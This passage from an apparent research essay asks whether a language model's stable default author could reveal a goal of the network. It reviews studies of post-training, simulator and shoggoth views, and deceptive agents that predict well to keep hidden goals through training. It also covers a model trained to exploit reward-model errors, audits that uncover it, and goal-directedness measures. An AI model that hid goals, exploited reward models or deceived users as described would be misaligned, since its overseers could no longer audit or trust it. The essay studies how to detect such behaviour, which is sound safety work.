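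When asked, the post-trained model could also report that the opening of its answer had been forced. Across five of the topics, it gave a probability of 56 to 99% that the researchers had written the opening. The researchers then replaced the network's stored activations for the open question with those for the matching specific question, and the probability fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth. The model therefore seems to check its answer against something it stored while reading the question. A mismatch between question and answer cannot explain why the model initially flagged "Haggis", which is a good answer to the food prompt.

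#### Where the favorite answers come from

A base model may already favor the same answers as its post-trained version. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general questions and answers plus 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images that models usually produce for them. The fine-tuned model still had a preferred image for four of the five topics.

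Fortier and colleagues then added one unusual metaphor per topic, such as time as a sandwich. The model did not use it and called time a river in 48% of samples. When they instead added an example of the image the model already favored, that image's share rose to between 48 and 92%, depending on the topic. The model could also be made to use the sandwich metaphor, but only after five to seven copies. They also got base models to converge in a similar way through prompting alone. So the wide spread of a base model's answers depends on the prompt leaving the author unspecified, and specifying an assistant may remove much of it.

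Post-training could have this effect by acting like a lower temperature, which can make an image nearly certain when it was only modestly more likely than the others. The model would then seem to have a strong preference for that image, though the image would be only somewhat more common in the corpus than the alternatives.

Post-training can make a model give nearly the same distribution of answers to differently worded prompts, which lowering the temperature would not do. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, used 15 tasks, such as naming a random digit, and introduced each answer in 100 ways, from "drum roll... your lucky number is:" to "According to my calculations, the number is". The base versions of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 gave very different distributions depending on the wording. One wording produced a peak at 7 and another favored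 1, and a lower temperature would have sharpened each peak separately. After SFT, nearly all the wordings produced the same distribution, which closely resembled one of the base model's original 100. DPO and RLVR mostly concentrated it further.

Samanta and colleagues picked the base distribution that best matched the result, so some resemblance was expected, but the loss of sensitivity to wording does not depend on that choice. A base model can treat the drum roll and the calculations as signs of different writers, whereas the post-trained models answered as if the same writer had written both.

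### Recognizing its own text

Post-trained models also predict the next token more confidently when they read their own writing. Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read answers to the same 20 questions from itself and four other post-trained models. The answers appeared as the Assistant's turn, as the user's turn or without a chat template. In all three formats, the model's next-token entropy was lowest on its own answers, and it was lower still when those answers appeared as the Assistant's turn. Asvin G. and Lindsey also had five models read one another's answers, to check that Llama's weren't simply easier to predict. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's.

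The base version of Llama showed no such gap, but it was reading the post-trained version's answers rather than its own. OLMo-3 32B provides a fairer comparison because each checkpoint read its own text. The base model had essentially no advantage on its own text. An advantage appeared after SFT, but only in the Assistant's turn. DPO extended it to the other formats, and RLVR widened it. Among post-trained models, the advantage also rose with size, from near zero at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

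The low entropy may not require any notion of a self. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured how one more token changes a model's entropy and fitted the relation

ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

Here H is the entropy before the token, ΔH is the change in entropy after it, and S is the token's surprise, which is high for unlikely tokens. The sensitivity a was similar for the base and post-trained models, so unusually predictable tokens make the next prediction more confident in both. The constant β was near zero on web text and strongly negative in dialogues, where the post-trained model became more confident even after tokens exactly as surprising as expected. A model's own text contains few surprises for it, so part of what looks like self-recognition may come from a mechanism the base model already has.

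### The Assistant as a reference for other personas

Low entropy alone cannot explain how the model answers when asked whether it wrote a text. The companion paper *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct denies writing famous texts it has memorized, even though its entropy on them is very low. But it claims summaries written by its base model about as confidently as its own, so it treats a fairly broad range of text as its own.

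In the main experiment, the model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles under each of 22 persona prompts, including librarian, pirate, dragon and Shakespeare. G. then asked the model whether it had written each summary, both under each of the 22 personas and as the Assistant, with no persona prompt. When the model answered under the same persona that had written the summary, it claimed authorship with an average probability of 78%.

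The less a persona resembled the Assistant, the less often the Assistant claimed that persona's summaries as its own. The rate of claims fell as the distance between the persona's average activations and the Assistant's grew (a correlation of −0.88). It also fell as the entropy gap grew, meaning how much more uncertain the model was when it read the text as the Assistant than when it read it as the persona that wrote it (−0.81). The two measurements correlated with each other at 0.66.

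One might expect the pirate to judge texts in the same way, by comparing how well they suit the pirate and how well they suit their actual author. For personas far from the Assistant, that comparison predicted the answers poorly. A better predictor was

H_Assistant(text) − H_evaluator(text)

where H is the model's average entropy while it reads the text in that role. The pirate tends to claim a text when the model finds it easier to predict as a pirate than as the Assistant, whoever wrote it.

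G. tested whether any other persona could replace the Assistant in this formula. For seven of the eight most distinctive evaluators, the Assistant ranked among the top three of 23 references. For evaluators that resemble the Assistant, it ranked 15th or lower, and the base model, which G. also tested, ranked between 11th and 19th. A rule that chose between predictors based on an evaluator's distance from the Assistant produced predictions that correlated at 0.47 with the answers of evaluators left out of the fit.

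G. suggests that the model is running a rough Bayesian test between two authors, the current persona and the Assistant. If so, post-training has narrowed the alternatives to the persona. An ideal base model would compare the persona with everyone else in the corpus, but this model would compare it mainly with the Assistant.

A smaller experiment shows the model moving away from the Assistant character. The model described what it thinks about when it looks at the stars, in the roles of a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. It then reprocessed each answer under a prompt that called it a helpful assistant. Over the first 20 tokens, its average surprise was two to three times as high as under the original prompt, and the gap had narrowed by token 80. G. interprets this as a posterior that starts at the Assistant and gradually shifts to the role. The shift may be quicker than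 it looks, because the curves are running averages and high surprise at the first few tokens raises the later values. The prompt also mentioned an assistant, so the experiment measures how long the influence of an author mentioned in the prompt lasts, and the result may differ for an author the model assumes by default.

All these results come from one model. The evidence that the Assistant serves as the reference is correlational, and G. did not test the proposed Bayesian mechanism by intervening on it. G. also did not ask a base model to judge authorship under different personas, so it cannot show whether base models have a reference character of their own.

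### When each change appears

The three differences between base and post-trained models do not all appear at the same stage. OLMo 3 models provide evidence on each. Fortier and colleagues compared 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions at every post-training stage, Asvin G. and Lindsey measured self-recognition, and Nguyen ran the coin-flip test.

| Measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
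|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of answers to one question | not compared | already high | slightly higher | similar or slightly higher |
| Lower entropy on own text | no | only in the Assistant's turn | in all formats | larger gap |
| Coin-flip score, plain text | 0.10 | about the same | 0.40 | about the same |

The high similarity between answers after SFT is consistent with the model having learned to estimate who is writing. SFT still trains the model to predict text, and the text it adds has, in effect, a single author, the Assistant. A model that learned this text well would become more certain about who is speaking in a dialogue, and its answers would become more alike. A narrow default therefore doesn't show that a model has acquired preferences about outcomes.

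The coin-flip result is harder to explain this way. The lean appears only with DPO, which ranks answers, and it affects a speaker whose lines the network did not train on. But DPO alone was not sufficient, since OLMo's Think models went through the same three stages and never developed the lean. Their DPO pairs contrasted strong and weak reasoning, while the Instruct models' pairs compared chat answers. Nguyen concludes that the lean probably comes from ranking the Assistant's conduct. Pretraining contains no such ranking, so a base model with a similar lean would have to get it from its training text or from some effect of prediction that these experiments did not examine.

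## Whether a stable default would reveal a goal of the network

Nguyen's results suggest that training a network on rankings of the Assistant's answers can give it a leaning that training on prediction alone did not. If a base model had an equally steady leaning, or wrote as the same author after every neutral prompt, an observer might conclude that the network had a goal. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what a goal would add to a learned estimate of who is writing.

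### What a goal would add

A goal of the network is a preference over outcomes that shapes its predictions whichever author it is predicting. Suppose a base model preferred that readers buy Harrow boots, an invented brand. Its reviews by satisfied customers would name Harrow slightly too often, its reviews by angry customers would mostly be about other brands, and its imitations of automatic stock lists would put Harrow near the top. These texts would not sound like the same author, so a network could have a goal without having a stable default author.

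Let q(text | prompt) be the probabilities that an ideal predictor of the corpus would give. A simple model of a goal multiplies them by a factor that grows with U, the value of the outcome:

p(text | prompt) ∝ q(text | prompt) · exp(β U(text))

β is the strength of the preference, and at β = 0 the network only predicts. If the factor is 1.5 times as large for a review that recommends Harrow as for one that doesn't, the network will recommend Harrow in 60% of reviews when it should do so in 50%.

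A wrong estimate of who is writing can have a similar effect. Suppose half of all reviewers are fans, who recommend Harrow 80% of the time, and half are critics, who recommend it 20% of the time. A network that overestimates the odds of a fan by a factor of 1.5 will recommend Harrow in 56% of reviews instead of 50%. Once the prompt makes it certain that the writer is a critic, the wrong estimate no longer matters and this network recommends Harrow the correct 20% of the time, while the network with the goal still does so 27% of the time.

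Bayes' rule also multiplies probabilities by a factor, so the formula would equally describe a network that had seen evidence for the outcome. One set of probabilities therefore doesn't show whether the network prefers that people buy Harrow, expects that they will, or has a habit of overusing the word "Harrow". The lean counts as a goal only if it still favors the outcome when different words lead to it. Marks and colleagues require slightly more in their informal definition of agency, which combines preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and behavior that brings about the preferred states.

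### Simulator, selector or agent

The case for a neutral simulator rests partly on janus's prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any aims and any competence up to its own. The aims in its output are therefore weak evidence about the network. janus would expect an agent that valued correct prediction to steer towards text that is easy to predict, try to become better at predicting, and resist being shut down, and would find all of this very surprising in a GPT model. Marks and colleagues call a similar position the operating system view, in which the network runs its characters as a computer runs programs.

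Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, has objected that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a network has to factor the product to predict the primes. A network's abilities can therefore exceed those of the people whose writing it predicts, and its internal workings need not resemble theirs. This seems right, since "simulator" describes the text sampled from the model and does not specify how the network computes its predictions. But the objection concerns ability, and being able to factor numbers does not make a network prefer one outcome to another.

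Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, criticize a narrower version of the simulator view, in which the network simulates one author at a time. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a good predictor also has to model the world around them. Hubinger and colleagues compare the corpus to the output of a camera, which the network predicts. That output depends on events in the world and on how developers collected and filtered the text. On this account, a default author is a guess about who writes and whose writing gets through the filters. They still agree with janus that the prediction orthogonality thesis seems basically right.

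Marks and colleagues describe a router, a light mechanism that selects personas, as falling between the simulator and a full agent. If a developer post-trains a model to keep users engaged, the network might learn to switch to whichever persona holds the user's attention, even if no persona has that aim. In another of their examples, a network can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. After being trained to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, the network switches to Bob when the subject comes up. The system as a whole then deceives the user, even though Bob is truthful about what he knows.

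A default author would be most revealing under the router view, because the router acts by choosing who speaks. But Marks and colleagues describe routers as a product of post-training. A base model also has to select among authors, and in the ideal case it uses the posterior, p(z | prompt), which doesn't depend on the consequences of the choice. Pretraining never rewards the model for choosing an author who keeps anyone engaged.

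The view at the far end of the range is that an agent lies behind all the personas. Marks and colleagues call this the shoggoth view, after a tentacled monster from horror fiction that internet memes show wearing a friendly mask. In the version they discuss, the post-trained network plays the Assistant for reasons of its own. They set aside a more extreme version, in which the base model is already such an agent and uses prediction itself as the mask.

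Hubinger and colleagues give the fullest account of how such an agent could arise. They list nine things a capable language model might be internally, from a loose collection of heuristics to a deceptive agent seeking power. They drop the ones they expect to predict too poorly at high levels of ability, such as an agent that cares only about grammatical sentences. The five that remain are two kinds of pure predictor, an agent that minimizes its prediction error, an agent that maximizes its accuracy over the long run, and the deceptive agent.

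Two of the considerations Hubinger and colleagues raise favor the deceptive agent. A network that predicts people needs machinery for long-term planning, because people plan, and training might repurpose that machinery. A pure predictor also has to store information about how its data were collected, whereas a deceptive agent could infer this when needed. But prediction is a very simple goal for a network that already has a model of the world, so a different goal could be only slightly simpler. Pretraining also rewards only next-token prediction, and information about being a network in training would improve a model's predictions only slightly on most text. Hubinger and colleagues judge the case for deception substantially weaker for predictive models than for systems trained towards more complex goals.

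These arguments make it unlikely that a base model has a goal, but they don't establish how unlikely, because they depend on which of two internal structures is simpler for a network to learn. Nobody knows how to measure that for a network of this size.

### Why stability is weak evidence

An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative. Suppose someone starts with a 1% probability that a base model has a goal in addition to its estimate of who is writing. One author type wrote 90% of the corpus, and the model nearly always writes as that type. The first row of the table uses the odds form of Bayes' rule to show how little this observation should change the person's mind. All the probabilities are invented.

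| Observation | Probability without a goal | Probability with a goal | Likelihood ratio | New probability of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The default is stable, and one type wrote 90% of the corpus | 95% | 99% | 1.04 | 1.04% |
| The default stays the same after retraining with that type's share cut to 10% | 2% | 60% | 30 | 23% |
| The default follows the new share | 98% | 40% | 0.41 | 0.4% |

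Both hypotheses predict a stable default, so observing one is almost no help in deciding between them. Their predictions differ for what happens after retraining, so a default that didn't change would raise the probability that the network has a goal from 1% to 23%.

That result depends on the 2% in the second row, which is the chance that the default stays the same for an innocent reason, such as the network fitting the new corpus badly. If that chance were 20%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 30 to 3, and the new probability would be 3%. Testing for a goal therefore consists largely of making innocent explanations unlikely.

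Repeating the experiment adds little evidence if the same flaw in the training setup could cause both results. If the results were independent, two with a likelihood ratio of 30 each would bring the probability to 90%.

A stable default is more informative when the corpus is mixed. If no type of author wrote more than 40% of the documents, but the model wrote as one type in 99% of samples at temperature 1, the model could not be a calibrated predictor of the corpus. A goal is one possible explanation for the difference, but not the only one.

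### Goals that leave no trace

An ordinary default also doesn't show that the network has no goal. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an agent whose goal isn't prediction might predict somewhat worse during pretraining because it is pursuing something else, in which case training works against the goal. Or it might predict as well as possible because this keeps it in the training process with its goal intact. The second kind of agent would have the same default authors as a pure predictor, in the same proportions.

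Experiments on default authors are among the least likely to expose such an agent. The prompts look like the beginnings of training documents, so an agent that behaved well in training would behave well here too. Hubinger and colleagues warn that purely behavioral tests can't verify the absence of deception. The defaults can't provide evidence for this agent either, because it predicts exactly what the pure predictor predicts, so the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever the result.

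A network could also keep a goal through training without deceiving anyone, if the goal barely increased its prediction error on the training text. Giving 60% to an outcome that occurs 50% of the time adds an average of 0.02 nats of prediction error at each such choice. If the choice comes up once in 10,000 tokens, the increase is 0.000002 nats per token, less than a millionth of Llama-3.1-8B's loss of 2.66 nats on ordinary text. Training pushes only weakly against such a bias, and not at all against one that affects only situations missing from the corpus.

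*Agents vs. Predictors: Concrete Differentiating Factors*, a follow-up to Hubinger and colleagues' work, describes a test for distinguishing a deceptive agent from a network that predicts one, since the two are easy to confuse. Suppose 99% of deceptive AI systems would recognize a certain trap. A network that is one deceptive agent will then usually avoid the trap in every sample. A network that predicts deceptive agents in general should sample from all of them, so about 1% of its samples should fall into the trap. With 300 samples, the chance that at least one does is 95%.

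By the same reasoning, a predictor's default authors should vary as much as the population does, while an agent's should vary less because an agent is a single draw from that population. A broad default is therefore some evidence that the network is a predictor, although an agent imitating a predictor would also produce one.

### Measurements on which the hypotheses disagree

Five measurements could distinguish a learned estimate of who writes from a goal that affects predictions.

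| Measurement | Learned estimate only | Goal as well |
|---|---|---|
| Change author shares in the corpus | Default moves by the same factor in odds | Default stays put, or moves but remains offset |
| Add evidence for a different author | Default gives way at the rate Bayes' rule sets | Default resists, or the outcome stays favored once the author is known |
| Compare predictions with held-out text | No systematic error in favor of the outcome | Persistent error in favor of the outcome |
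| Look for an internal cause in unrelated documents | Different causes, and none where authorship makes no difference | One state shifts outcomes everywhere |
| Change which words lead to the outcome | Wording follows the author | Wording changes and the outcome stays favored |

#### Author shares and contrary evidence

On the population reading, the log-odds of an author type in the samples should follow its log-odds in the corpus along a line with a slope of 1. The line would be flat if the network aimed for a fixed result, such as British spelling in 30% of documents. But the preference in the formula above multiplies odds by a constant, so a preference for one type of author would raise the whole line and leave its slope at 1. An experimenter who checked only whether the default changes with the corpus would miss this preference.

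A raised line can also have causes other than a goal. Developers may have repeated some sources, or the type's documents may have come late in training, when documents seem to count for more. The slope can also be wrong without a goal. Krestnikov's small networks gave a slope of about 0.6 with no sign of one. If a byline at the start names the author's type, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 doubles the slope. Greedy decoding is worse, because the model would name the same type whether that type had 60% or 90% of the documents, so the experimenter would see a default that seemed fixed.

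Suppose the odds after a neutral opening are 9 to 1 that the author is a reporter rather than a diarist, and each further sentence favors the diarist by 3 to 1. The odds should be even after two more sentences and 9 to 1 for the diarist after four. A network that gave each sentence half its proper weight in log-odds would need eight sentences to reach 9 to 1 for the diarist. A network that updated at the normal rate but started at 27 to 1 for the reporter, because its prior was wrong or because it preferred reporters by a constant factor, would need five.

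Slow updating could therefore come from a preference about authors, a mistaken prior, poor inference, or the network copying its own earlier words. A lean toward the default author that remained after pages of evidence had settled who was writing, as with the Harrow critic, would be stronger evidence of a preference.

To know how strongly a sentence should count as evidence about its author, the experimenter needs its probability under each type of author. One could train a separate small model on each type's documents and compare the two models' probabilities for the sentence. This works best for an artificial mixture of sources, where the experimenter knows who wrote every document.

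*Agents vs. Predictors* suggests giving the model information about the population instead of the individual. A forum's header might state, for example, that most members are retired nurses. A predictor should then write more posts by nurses, while a network with a fixed preference about who speaks would change less. However, the test requires that the model treats the header as accurate, and an agent may also have reasons to respond to such information. The essay therefore recommends using such tests to rank models by how much they resemble predictors, not to classify a single model.

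#### Worse predictions

The third measurement is the most direct because pretraining penalizes every error. The experimenter collects passages from held-out documents, each ending just before the text reveals whether the outcome occurs, and compares the model's probabilities with the actual results. With 2,000 passages in which the outcome occurs half the time, the standard error of the observed rate is 1.1 percentage points. A model that gave the outcome an average probability of 60% would be easy to detect, even though this bias would barely change its average loss on ordinary text.

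Networks also make systematic errors without preferring anything. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model assigned 56% probability to correct solutions, although they made up 50% of its corpus. By the formula for the loss from a lean, this added about 0.007 nats per problem. Few people would conclude that the network valued truth, since random mistakes are harder to learn. An error is probably due to poor fit if it shrinks as the network gets larger and trains longer, but an error that persists or grows needs another explanation.

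This measurement can also test for the agent that maximizes its long-run accuracy. Hubinger and colleagues note that such an agent might accept a poor prediction now to make later text easier to predict. When a document could become either a repetitive list or a lively argument, the agent would give the list too much probability. Its own text should then be easier for it to predict than human text. The base models that Kang and colleagues compared mostly showed the reverse, which is modest evidence against a strong preference for predictable text.

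Low temperatures and loops can produce text that seems to show this preference, so the comparison should use samples at temperature 1 and focus on the point where the text first goes one way or the other.

#### One cause in unrelated documents

If a network preferred that people buy Harrow boots, one internal state might make the brand more likely to appear in reviews, news stories and stock lists. An experimenter could find a direction in the activations that predicts favorable mentions in reviews, remove it while the model writes other kinds of text, and see whether the bias toward the brand disappears there.

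Documents without a personal author are especially useful. If a program sorts boots by stock number, no belief about the author's tastes should affect where the Harrow brand appears in the list. If removing a direction from reviews also changed the order of the list, neither the document reading nor the population reading would easily explain it. A reported coin flip is useful for a similar reason, since the speaker's wishes shouldn't affect how the coin lands.

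But a network can use the same state in many documents for reasons unrelated to outcomes. The huge activations at the first token appear whatever the text is about, and they seem to work as a constant that the architecture needs. A direction for pleasant language could also raise the probability of anything people usually mention in a good mood. The experimenter would therefore have to show that removing the state eliminates the lean and leaves other predictions mostly intact. Even then, a shared representation of which events are likely could also explain the lean, as it could for the harmless-task lean that Nguyen found inside OLMo's base model.

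Stories need particular care because the agency in a model's output may belong to the narrative instead of to any character, a possibility Marks and colleagues consider. A model trained on thousands of novels may predict that the villain will lose. Its stories will then favor certain outcomes whoever narrates them, because published fiction does.

#### The same outcome through different words

The last measurement varies how a review affects Harrow's sales. In an ordinary review, praise helps sales. In another document, readers distrust the critic so much that they buy whatever he condemns. A network that preferred Harrow's success should praise the boots in the first case and have the critic condemn them in the second. If it only tended to write favorably about Harrow, it would praise them in both.

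This is close to the definition of an agent that Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2023) propose in *Discovering Agents*. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions influenced the world differently. Applying this definition requires an intervention, since nobody can tell from a single steady pattern of behavior whether the system would adapt.

The main alternative explanation is that the model is predicting an author who has the goal. A salesman would praise Harrow to most readers and try another approach with contrary ones, and a model that predicts salesmen well should do the same. The test therefore has to include authors who would lose money if Harrow did well and authors who have never heard of it. The bias in Harrow's favor has to appear with all of these authors before it can be attributed to the network.

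A negative result can also be misleading, because a network may fail to predict that condemnation would help. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a method by Everitt and colleagues that addresses this problem. The experimenter first tests what a model can do in controlled settings, works out the best behavior available to it, and then measures how far it uses those abilities for the goal. Here, the experimenter would first ask the model to predict how readers will react to the critic. If it can't, its reviews are not evidence about its preferences.

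### Planted goals as a control

A base model passing all five tests is reassuring only if a model with a goal would have failed them. The way to find out is to build a model with a goal and run the same tests on it. Without this control, the values in the "probability with a goal" column of the likelihood-ratio table remain guesses.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tried something like this with a post-trained model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained it on invented documents claiming that reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training, overrate certain odd features, such as chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that this training had not rewarded, so its behavior changed with the task while the outcome, a high score, stayed the same.

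Four teams then examined the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. Auditors can therefore find a planted objective, but the fourth team's failure is a reason to be cautious about tests that use only a model's output.

That model is an imperfect control because its objective was trained into the Assistant's answers, whereas a goal of the network has to affect every author. To plant such a goal, an experimenter could have a base model continue many kinds of documents, reward a chosen outcome in all of them, and penalize the model for moving away from its original probabilities. The best solution to this training problem is the formula at the start of this section, with the original model in place of q. The size of the penalty sets β, so the experimenter could plant weak, medium and strong preferences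 and find out how strong one must be before each test detects it.

The comparison would also need a model with no planted goal and one trained on a skewed corpus, whose default is unusual only because of who wrote the text. If the tests flag the skewed-corpus model as often as the one with the goal, they are detecting unusual defaults rather than goals. A third model could have a planted habit, such as overusing the word "Harrow" regardless of the consequences. The people running the tests shouldn't know which model is which.

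Even after planting a goal, an experimenter can't be sure what the network has learned. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it is very hard to tell whether training on rewards produces an agent that pursues the reward or a predictor that now assumes a situation in which high-reward text is likely. The experimenter would have to check, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did, that the lean also appears in cases the training never rewarded. Even a verified control represents only goals that someone planted on purpose. A goal that arose during pretraining might be vaguer or more spread out in the network, and a goal that an agent hid would be harder to find than either kind.

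### Formal measures of goal-directedness

The five measurements give separate results, which a formal measure could put on one scale. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when this helps predict its behavior. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

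For a single choice among n options, their measure is

MEG = max_β E[ log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

Here s is what the system observes, d is its choice, and the average is over the choices it actually makes. The comparison policy π_β gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β · expected utility). Varying β covers every level of competence, so an unskilled agent can still count as goal-directed. The measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness because each comparison policy is as random as its level of success allows.

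In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and it moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting comparison policy also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. It predicts the mouse's moves with an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options.

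The measure gives an unwanted result when applied directly to a base model. Suppose 80% of complaining customers in the corpus ask for a refund. An ideal predictor writes 80% of its complaining customers that way, so it scores 0.19 for the goal of having customers ask for refunds, the same as the mouse scored for cheese. This happens because the measure uses random choice as its baseline. Although that is sensible for a mouse, the neutral behavior for a language model is to match its corpus.

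Replacing 1/n with q, the ideal predictor's probability, and building the comparison policies from q as well fixes this. The ideal predictor then scores zero for every goal, and a model that gives 60% probability to an outcome that occurs 50% of the time in the corpus scores 0.02 nats. MacDermott and colleagues interpret their measure as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. The modified version can be read as the evidence for a goal over plain prediction. At 0.02 nats per choice, the likelihood ratio would reach 30 after about 170 independent choices. This assumes the only alternative to a goal is a perfectly calibrated predictor. Real base models are not perfectly calibrated, so a fair comparison would also include predictors with ordinary errors.

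MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal that its choices can't affect, which bears on the argument that pretraining gives a network no reason to acquire preferences. During pretraining, the network can't influence the text it reads, because the next token comes from the corpus whatever the network predicted. But its predictions do influence how training changes its weights. A deceptive agent would act through that influence, and a causal model that left it out would give such an agent a score of zero by construction.

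The measure also ignores direction. A mouse that reliably avoided the cheese would score as high as one that reliably found it, and a network that steered readers away from Harrow would score as high as one that steered them toward it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that adding a sign could separate the two cases. When the goal is unknown, they search a class of possible utility functions for those that best predict the behavior. If the class is large enough, some function will fit the chance patterns in any sample, so the experimenter should choose the function using one set of documents and score it on another.

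Rajcic and Søgaard think the project can't yield an objective measurement. One of their objections is that behavior doesn't show how precisely to state a goal. A mouse that heads for cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and its path through the maze is the same in each case. A base model that favored Harrow in boot reviews could likewise have a preference for Harrow, leather goods or cheerful endings. They also object that the score depends on how the researcher draws the causal model. The simple model fails when two mice respond to each other, and the more complex ones take a great deal of computation.

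They also don't think that looking inside the network avoids the problem. They discuss Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers on the activations of systems that had learned from sparse or dense rewards, and who treated sparse rewards as the mark of goal-directedness. A classifier trained this way depends on the researchers' decision about which examples count as having a goal.

These objections weaken a statement such as "this model has a goal-directedness of 0.02" when it is taken as a fact about the model alone. They weaken comparisons less. If the experimenter fixes the outcome, the documents and the baseline in advance, a base model that scores as high as a copy with a planted preference has something in common with that copy, whatever one calls it. Experiments could also help state the goal more precisely. For example, documents about leather bags could distinguish a preference for Harrow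 from a preference for leather.

A goal inferred this way would still be useful only if it predicted what the network does elsewhere. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt ask the closely related question of how well one can infer an agent's beliefs from its behavior, and how reliably those beliefs then predict what it does in new situations. For a default author, the new situation could be as ordinary as a longer document. A tendency toward one author that appeared after "Actually," and disappeared by the second page would hardly be worth calling a goal.
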